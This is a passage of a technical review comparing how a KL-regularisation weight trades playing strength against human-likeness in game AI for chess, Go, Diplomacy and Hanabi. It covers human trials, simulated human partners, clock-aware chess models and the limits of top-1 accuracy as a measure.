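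### Hanabi with casual and expert partners

For the first trial, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through social media, Hanabi forums and discussion groups. Each tester played one game with a human expert, one with piKL3 and one with a simpler program, BR-BC, in random order. BR-BC learned, without a penalty, the best reply to the original human model. The human experts had each played for more than 500 hours. Testers couldn't discuss conventions with any partner beforehand, and both programs paused before moving so that their speed wouldn't reveal that they were programs.

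| Testers | Number | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners | 17 | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts | 14 | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

piKL3 and BR-BC did about equally well overall. piKL3 led by 0.45 points, far below the margin of error, and most of that lead comes from a single game. The figures for the two newcomers imply one score of 20 and one of zero with piKL3, and the 20 alone adds 0.36 points to its average over all testers. BR-BC was slightly ahead among beginners and intermediate players.

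Hu and colleagues conclude that both programs outperformed the human experts, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. If we treat the groups of games as independent, piKL3's lead of 2.64 points over the experts is about 1.35 standard errors. Every tester played with all three partners, so comparing each tester's scores across partners could be more precise, but the published averages don't show by how much.

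Expert testers, by contrast, scored higher with another expert (23.14) than with piKL3 (19.29). A likely reason is the mismatch of conventions described earlier, since both programs learned from Board Game Arena, where few experts play.

The second trial used only expert players, who alternated between the two programs for up to 20 games in total. They knew which program they were playing with and earned $0.60 for every point.

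| Program | Games | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR-BC | 111 | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.5% ± 4.0 |
| piKL3 | 113 | 22.23 ± 0.52 | 31.9% ± 4.4 |

Here piKL3 did better on both measures, but the results don't establish that it is better. The published p-values, 0.097 for the score and 0.058 for perfect games, match one-sided tests, which check only whether piKL3 is better. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11. Repeated games by the same expert also aren't fully independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

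piKL3 and BR-BC differ in the human model they trained with, the penalty during training and the search during play. Hu and colleagues did not have the resources to test these differences separately, so even a clear win for piKL3 would not have isolated the effect of λ.

The trials show that scores with a model can be a poor predictor of scores with people. BR-BC averaged 23.19 points with the human model it trained on but 16.73 with the testers. Without its final search step, piKL3 scored about 23 with the improved model, while the full program scored 17.18 with the testers. Both gaps are about six points, several times the difference between neighbouring values of λ on much of the Hanabi curve.

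### Human stand-ins in the 2025 Hanabi challenge

Human trials are slow and expensive, so Dizdarević and colleagues created programs to stand in for human partners. They trained a human model on the hanab.live games and then improved it through self-play with a penalty. The training minimises

(1 − λ) · (reinforcement-learning loss) + λ · KL(τ‖π).

In this formula λ is a share between 0 and 1, so its values can't be compared with those in the search experiments. The two stand-ins for two-player games used 0.3 and 0.2, and the two for three-player games used 0.1 and 0.15.

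The two-player stand-ins averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, 3 to 4 points more than the human models they started from. The share of games that scored zero fell from between 11% and 18% to 0.1% or less, but average top-1 accuracy also fell, from 67% to 63%. The stand-ins are therefore regularised agents themselves, stronger and slightly less human-like than models trained only by imitation.

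#### A sweep of λ in training

Dizdarević and colleagues also trained eight two-player agents from the same human model, varying only λ. The score columns below come from 5,000 games that each agent played with a copy of itself.

| λ | Top-1 accuracy | Cross-entropy | Perfect games | Zero-score games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human model alone | 67.4% | 0.468 | – | – |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 0.469 | 23.3% | 2.3% |
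| 0.50 | 66.3% | 0.481 | 25.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 0.495 | 31.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 0.548 | 36.4% | 0 |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 0.628 | 32.0% | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 0.725 | 27.0% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 1.369 | 4.9% | 0 |
| 0 | 32.7% | 7.385 | 2.9% | 0 |

The average score rises from 19.53 for the human model to a peak of 23.42 at λ = 0.13, and is lowest at the two ends of the range. Training without a penalty is dominated, as unregularised search was in the piKL-SPARTA sweep. Accuracy also falls slowly at first and then quickly. The agent doesn't predict people better than the human model at any value of λ, perhaps because these players score so well that their model has fewer blunders to correct.

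The agents' results with the plain human model are more relevant to how they would play with people. Agents trained at λ = 0 and 0.01 scored lower with the human model than two copies of that model score together, even though they do well with copies of themselves. Agents trained at the larger values of λ generally raised the human model's score. This test covers a much wider range of λ than any of the human trials described here, but it favours large values because the partner is the network that the penalty pulls the agents towards.

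#### Prediction and partnership come apart

In the challenge, researchers train agents with only a small set of human games and then test them with the hidden stand-ins. The table shows some of the first two-player results, each from 1,000 games. The methods that use human data were trained on 1,000 human games.

| Method | Average score with the stand-ins | Cross-entropy on human moves |
|---|---|---|
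| Off-belief learning, no human data | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best reply to the human model | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Self-play with a penalty, λ = 0.25 | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Self-play without a penalty or human data | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Human model alone | 2.12 | 0.86 |

Off-belief learning trains an agent to rely on what the hints literally establish and avoid arbitrary conventions. It used no human games and scored highest. The regularised agent predicted human moves better but scored more than 8 points lower, probably because its human model matched only 46% of moves, compared with 67% for a model trained on the full collection. A penalty that keeps play close to a poor model may preserve the model's mistakes. In three-player games, which had no off-belief learning result, the regularised agent scored 14.03 and the best reply 11.89.

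With the full collection, a best response trained without a penalty scored 22.59 with the two-player stand-ins, close to the 22.76 the stand-ins scored with each other. Its cross-entropy on human moves was 5.00, compared with 0.54 for the stand-ins. A program can therefore play well with these stand-ins while giving very little probability to many of the moves people make.

People may be less forgiving than the stand-ins, which were built from the same collection of games as the model the best reply trained with. A person might also lose trust in a partner for the rest of the game after seeing a strange hint. Dizdarević and colleagues did not test the stand-ins against people's actual reactions, and they call direct play with people the ultimate validation.

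### How much of the curve the human trials cover

The success of Diplodocus and the encouraging results for piKL3 suggest that programs can gain a lot of strength from regularised training without becoming bad partners for people. These results don't show which λ is best. Diplodocus varied λ only in training, piKL3 differed in several ways at once from the agent it was compared with, and Cicero used a single design. Allie's online chess trial didn't vary λ either.

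DORA's low score agrees with the sweeps, in which programs that played very differently from humans did badly with partners. The trials provide almost no evidence about the shape of the curve between that extreme and a heavy penalty. BR-BC's results even suggest that a program doesn't need a penalty if it trains with a reasonable human model, at least when it plays with casual Hanabi players.

A fairly small trial against people could fill part of this gap in Diplomacy. In the piKL-Hedge sweep, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the score by 23 points against human models and by 14 in the mixed pools. With 50 games per setting, as in the Diplodocus tournament, the standard error of a difference is about 5.7 points, so a similar difference against people would probably be detectable. Confirming a 1-point difference, like the one between the two versions of Diplodocus, would take about 6,400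 games per version.

In Hanabi, reducing λ from 2 to 0.5 added only 0.66 points when one player searched and the other followed the human model. Scores in the expert trial varied by about 6 points from game to game, so detecting a gain that small would take more than 600 games at each setting. If a smaller λ instead caused frequent misunderstandings with people, the loss could be larger and take fewer games to detect.

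## The four games compared, and what the measurements leave out

Jacob and colleagues measured top-1 accuracy in all four games, so the sweeps fit in one table. The fifth column shows how far accuracy fell below the human model's at the setting that produced the strongest play.

| Game | Human model's accuracy | Best accuracy | Strongest setting | Accuracy lost there (points) | Dominated settings |
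|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Maia1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% (c_puct = 2) | c_puct = 0.5 | 0.8 | human model, c_puct = 10 and 5 |
| Go | 57.8% | 58.5% (c_puct = 2) | c_puct = 0.5 | 0.7 | human model, c_puct = 10 and 5 |
| Diplomacy | between 46% and 52.5% | about the same (λ = 0.1) | λ = 0.001 | 6.5 at most | human model, every λ below 0.001 |
| Hanabi | 63.6% | 63.7% (λ = 20) | λ = 0.5 | 7.6 | human model, λ = 0 |

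The Diplomacy accuracies appear only in a chart, so the table gives the range that the chart's axis and the reported differences allow.

These percentages don't show which game has the most predictable players. A Hanabi player has at most 20 legal actions, while a Go player can have over 300. In Diplomacy, the figure counts orders to single units rather than complete actions.

In all four games, strength first rises with little or no loss of accuracy, and then accuracy starts to fall. The fall gets steeper in chess, Go and Hanabi. The Diplomacy settings are too far apart to tell whether it does there too.

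The games differ in how much strength search adds without a measurable loss of accuracy. In chess and Go, search reaches 87% of its largest measured Elo lead while its accuracy is still above the human model's. In Hanabi, λ = 5 gives 69% of the largest gain in score, with a loss of accuracy within the margin of error. In Diplomacy, λ = 0.1 gives only 18% of the largest gain.

Two features of the experiment probably lower the Diplomacy figure. The next λ tested after 0.1 is ten times smaller, so the range in which play gets stronger without becoming less human-like may extend well below 0.1. The human model also played its Diplomacy games at a temperature of 0.5, which removes many unlikely orders before search. In the main matches of the other three games, it sampled from its full distribution, so the measured gain from search includes the benefit of removing unlikely moves.

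### The weights on a common scale

λ is a price in units of the game's result, so comparing it across games requires dividing by the range of possible results. That range is 2 in chess and Go (from −1 to 1), 1 in Diplomacy, and 50 in Hanabi (from −25 to 25).

| λ as a share of the range | Chess and Go | Diplomacy | Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 14% | 10% | 40% |
| Smallest λ with no measurable loss of accuracy | 7% | 10% | 10% |
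| Greatest strength | 3.6% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Smallest λ tested above zero | 3.6% | 0.001% | 1% |

Setting λ to about a tenth of the score range causes no measurable loss of accuracy in any of the games. Designers could use this as a convenient rule, but the agreement between games may be partly luck. λ acts on the differences in value between the moves available at one moment, and the full range is a crude guide to those differences. One careless chess move can turn a win into a loss, while a single turn of Diplomacy rarely changes the expected score by close to its full range.

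The choice of range is also debatable. In any Hanabi position, the possible final scores differ by at most 25 points, and dividing by 25 would double the Hanabi percentages. Tree search penalises the reversed KL divergence, so the same λ leaves more probability on bad moves in chess and Go than in the other two games. A better scale would be the typical spread in value among the moves people consider, which determines the start of the predicted curve.

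The λ that gives the strongest play varies far more between games than the λ that predicts human moves most accurately. The strongest settings for chess and Diplomacy differ by a factor of 36. Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design, because the chess and Go programs were still getting stronger at the smallest λ tested.

### Why accuracy rises in chess and Go

The free stretch by itself is weak evidence about how people think. The regularised formula would produce it even if people chose exactly as the human model predicts, because strength rises while the top move is still the same in most positions. But if people did choose that way, accuracy could never exceed the human model's. It does in chess and Go, so people must depart from the networks' predictions towards moves that score higher in the search.

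If the players are calculating, that would explain this, and also why the gains are larger for strong players and slow games. But Hanabi seems to contradict this explanation, because people clearly outplay the Hanabi model when it samples its moves, yet search hardly improves the model's accuracy.

The reason may be that top-1 accuracy depends only on the model's most probable moves. When the Hanabi model always plays those, it already outscores the people it imitates, so making those moves stronger wouldn't bring it closer to how they play. In chess, search likewise adds little accuracy to Maia1100, which at low temperature seems to outplay the players it imitates, and more to Maia1900, which doesn't.

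If this is right, search at a large λ should improve cross-entropy in Hanabi even though accuracy stays flat. Cross-entropy should be lowest where the program's expected result equals that of people. That would be near λ = 10, where two searching players average 15.23 points, close to the 15.88 that people averaged. This estimate is rough because the theory concerns single decisions, not whole games, but testing it with the existing programs would take little effort.

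The Diplomacy result is harder to explain. Jacob and colleagues did measure cross-entropy there, and at λ = 0.1 the search only equalled the human model. A larger, untested λ might do better. If not, a one-turn search may capture too little of how people prepare an attack over several turns.

How far ahead people plan also depends on their experience. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), a model with shallow planning generally predicted people's moves in unfamiliar games better than a model of an expert player did. This agrees with the chess results for 1100-rated players, whose moves become much harder to predict when search has too much influence.

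### Why too little regularisation can cost strength

As λ falls, strength in Diplomacy and Hanabi peaks at a small positive λ and then declines, while in chess and Go it rises to the end of the sweep. But the chess and Go sweeps stop at 3.6% of the range, before reaching the levels where Diplomacy and Hanabi peak (0.1% and 1%). Above 3.6%, strength in Diplomacy and Hanabi also rises every time λ falls, so the different curves may not reflect a difference between kinds of games.

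If errors in the value estimates cause the peaks, they should affect all four games, because all the estimates come from human play. Wrong predictions of the other players should matter most in games where a good result depends on a partner.

The evidence points to wrong predictions. In Hanabi games played with the most probable moves, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0 reduces the score about thirteen times as much when both players search as when only one does. In Diplomacy, the advantage of the best λ over unregularised search also depends heavily on the other players.

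In chess and Go, a wrong prediction of the opponent usually does less harm, because a move that works against the best reply also works against worse ones. A peak at low λ in those games would therefore be better evidence of errors in the values. Testing for such a peak would require far more than 50 playouts, because at 50 a very small c_puct also stops the search from exploring.

### What top-1 accuracy leaves out

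In the main chess, Go and Hanabi matches, the program sampled its moves, but top-1 accuracy depends only on its most probable move. Each operating point therefore combines the strength of sampled play with the human-likeness of always choosing the most probable move.

In the earlier three-move example, people choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A program that always plays A matches them 60% of the time. A program that samples from the same probabilities matches them only 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), although its choices are distributed exactly like theirs. Two people drawn from this population would also agree 46% of the time. A program can therefore match people's moves more often than another person would by always playing the most common move, with none of the variety in human play.

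Accuracy also doesn't show whether a program has kept the habits that make play look human. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared the moves of Maia with those of Leela, a self-play engine, to check for biases that earlier research had found in human players. Maia preferred captures and checks and castled more often, as people do, but it didn't avoid backward moves any more than Leela did. Repeating the comparison at each λ would show which habits search removes first.

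#### Positions from other people's games

Every accuracy test uses positions that people reached. If the program chooses a strange move, the test still goes on to the next position from the human game. In a real game, the program would have to play on from its strange move, and its networks might be less reliable in the positions that follow. Accuracy could then overstate how human a whole game looks.

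The style measure of Sogliuzzo and colleagues shares this weakness, because the program makes a single move in each position from the champions' games.

*Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024) compares statistics from full rounds of this shooting game, played by bots against each other, with statistics from human play. By these measures, the bots that learned from professionals were closer to people than bots with handwritten rules. However, the learned bots were sometimes too passive, so more of them survived for a long time. Researchers could easily miss this fault if they tested only single decisions, because waiting is often reasonable at any given moment. For chess, researchers could let the program play complete games at each λ and compare their length, openings and blunders with those of human games.

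#### Average players and individuals

The sweeps compare the program with a group of players, such as everyone rated 1900 to 1999. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work showing that individual players can be identified from a few of their games, so people in such a group have distinct habits. A program might match many players' moves fairly often and still not resemble any one of them, for example by switching between their styles from one move to the next.

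When Sogliuzzo and colleagues adapted Maia-2 to single champions, without search, the accuracy and style measures mostly agreed. Accuracy rose most for Alekhine and Anand, by 1.4 and 1.1 points, and style divergence also fell most for those two, by 0.046 and 0.054. Fischer was an exception, since accuracy rose by 0.8 points but style divergence hardly changed. The two measures disagreed strongly only when the researchers added search, which makes it more likely that the improvement in style came from something specific to the search, such as the greater variety of its moves.

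### Moves made in time trouble

Chess tests usually exclude openings and time trouble, which removes many of the positions. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, applied Maia-3's test rules to blitz games from May 2026, and the rules excluded 29% of the positions.

They trained two 23-million-parameter networks with Maia-3's architecture on the same Lichess games. One network also received the time control, both players' remaining time, and the time spent on the last eight half-moves. The table gives the networks' top-1 accuracy on about 1.49 million moves, including those in openings and time trouble.

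| Time left, as a share of the starting time | Without the clock | With the clock | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 50% | 54.18% | 54.76% | 0.58 |
| 20–50% | 58.60% | 59.41% | 0.81 |
| 5–20% | 58.45% | 59.60% | 1.15 |
| below 5% | 56.61% | 59.05% | 2.45 |
| all moves | 55.46% | 56.19% | 0.73 |

Monroe and colleagues leave out moves made in time trouble because they tend to be noisier. Yet the network that takes the clock as an input predicts moves made with less than 5% of the time left better than moves made with more than 50% left. This doesn't prove that hurried players are more consistent, because positions late in a game are often simpler, but their moves are clearly predictable enough to study.

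The networks differ more in the quality of their moves. Dziwniel and Lu measured how far each move falls short of Stockfish's best, in hundredths of a pawn. People's average loss rises from 60 when they have plenty of time to 136 when they have less than 5% of it left. Under that time pressure, the average loss of the network without the clock is 14.9 lower than people's, while that of the network with the clock is within 1.4 of it.

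The researchers also checked whether the clock causes the difference. In real positions with less than 5% of the time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the network with the clock on 11.4%, and the one without it on 9.5%. When the researchers gave the network with the clock the same positions but a clock showing plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. The results on move quality come from one training run per network. The gain in accuracy is better established, because it also appeared in three pairs of shorter runs.

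A human model that isn't given the clock already plays too well in time trouble, and search would improve its moves further. So the best λ in those positions is probably larger than the best λ in Jacob and colleagues' sweep, which covered only players with at least 30 seconds left. For very short times, the best setting may be no search at all. Dziwniel and Lu point out that Allie receives the time control but not the remaining time, so its adaptive search can't get shorter when a player is about to run out of time.

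A larger, 79-million-parameter network with clock information scored 57.9% under Maia-3's own test rules, compared with 57.5% for Maia-3. On all moves, the figures were 56.8% and 55.5%. With less than 5% of the time left, the larger network led by 4.9 points, but its lead shrank by 4.3 points when Dziwniel and Lu replaced its clock information with that of random positions. Maia-3 learned only from blitz games without time trouble, so the comparison outside its own test rules reflects its training data more than its design.

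Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, reports a bigger effect in rapid games. Giving Otter, a small network, the last 20 moves added 5.24 points of accuracy, and the clock added another 2.38, bringing it to 55.23%. Without either, it would have scored about 47.6%. Maia-2, which also uses only the current position, reached 52.0% on the Allie test set. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that part of Otter's gain came from a weak starting point.

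### Do people's judgements follow accuracy?

No published study appears to have asked people to compare programs that differ only in λ. The nearest evidence in chess comes from comparisons of whole programs. Allie with search was more accurate than Maia, and slightly more people strongly agreed that it was human-like. *Maia-2* (2024) describes an experiment in which people on Lichess played either Maia-2 or an older Maia, chosen at random. They asked for a rematch with Maia-2 in 41.2% of cases, almost one percentage point more often than with the older Maia. Maia-2 is also slightly more accurate.

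Both results agree with the accuracy measurements, but they are weak evidence. The programs differ in many ways, and people may want a rematch because a game was fun, whether or not their opponent seemed human.

Players notice things other than the choice of move, such as Allie's long pauses before obvious moves. Dziwniel and Lu found that the move a person plays helps to predict how long they think. Their network's average error was 2.33 seconds when it used the person's move and 3.75 seconds when it didn't. In severe time trouble, people took 1.2 seconds on average, while a version of the network that didn't use the clock predicted 3.1 seconds. A program that paused that long would stand out at any λ. Dziwniel and Lu haven't tested their own network with people, and they caution that better statistics may not make it feel more realistic.

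Asking people to pick out the program would be more direct. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes such a test for chess. Participants receive 30 segments from games, with the openings removed, and try to identify which of the two players is a program. They also rate on a five-point scale how human their opponent seemed and how much they enjoyed the game. Running this test at several values of λ would show whether people notice a loss of one or two points of accuracy.

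The Counter-Strike study tested a different kind of program, but it gives some idea of what to expect. People watched videos and ranked four sets of players by how well their movement matched what the viewers expected of humans. Human players came first and the bots that learned from professionals came second. This ranking agrees with the statistics of the bots' play.

In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), people watched pairs of videos and chose the more human-like behaviour. The best program won 71% of its comparisons, and recordings of real people won 74%. Because even the human recordings fell well short of 100%, a similar test in chess would need human games as a baseline.

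The choice of recordings can also distort the result. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) used a similar procedure with 22 evaluators. For each agent and task, it ranked 25 recordings by a score that combined success and measured human-likeness, then showed evaluators only clips from the top five. This treated every agent alike, but the evaluators never saw an agent's typical or worst behaviour. A chess program could look human in its five best games but not in most of the others.

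### How much of the gap is human variety

The most accurate settings in the sweeps match 54.3% of human moves in chess, 58.5% in Go and 63.7% in Hanabi, and about half of unit orders in Diplomacy. Many of the chess program's mismatches would still be moves that another player of the same rating might have chosen.

*CogniPlay* (2025), which describes a human-like program for many games, calls perfect accuracy an unrealistic goal. It suggests estimating the upper limit from how consistent the human data are, for example by checking how often people make the same choice in the same position. This is difficult in chess because positions that occur in many games come mostly from the opening, which the tests leave out. People may agree much more or much less in a middlegame position that nobody has seen before.

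The limit also depends on the information the program is given. A choice that looks random from the board alone may be predictable from the player's rating, the remaining time or the previous moves. On the Allie test set, accuracy rose from 51.6% with the nearest Maia network to 57.1% with Maia-3, so at least 5.5 points of the older networks' misses were not due purely to variety in human play. It is unknown how much of the remaining 43% is predictable.

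If most of the misses occur because people choose different moves in the same position, a one-point loss of accuracy on these curves is a larger share of what any program could achieve.

### How far the sweeps reach

None of the sweeps measures human-likeness at far superhuman strength, because all four programs evaluate positions with networks trained on human games or by having the human model play the game out. In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues refined the value network by having the human model play four to eight phases from positions in human games, then training the network on the resulting evaluations. Even with λ = 0, each program searches for the move that does best if play continues roughly as it would between people.

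Hanabi leaves little room to improve on good human play, because the maximum score is 25 and teams in the released hanab.live games average 23.4. The strongest setting averages 23.7 when it always plays its most probable move. Chess and Go leave much more room, since existing engines are far stronger than any program in the sweeps.

Engines without a human model provide a few isolated measurements at that level. Stockfish at depth 15 is roughly 11 points less accurate at predicting human moves than the chess search with the smallest c_puct, and KataGo's strongest network in the comparison is roughly 14 points less accurate than the Go search. No curve was measured between these engines and the searches.

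Those engines are probably a poor guide to what a regularised superhuman program would do. In Hanabi, even a small penalty more than doubled accuracy, probably by settling choices between nearly equal moves in favour of human habit. Strong engines also rate several moves almost equally in many positions, and a light penalty could make them choose the most human of these with very little loss of strength. KataGo already combines a human network with superhuman value estimates, so measuring its accuracy and win rate at a range of penalty weights would extend the Go curve into the unmeasured region.
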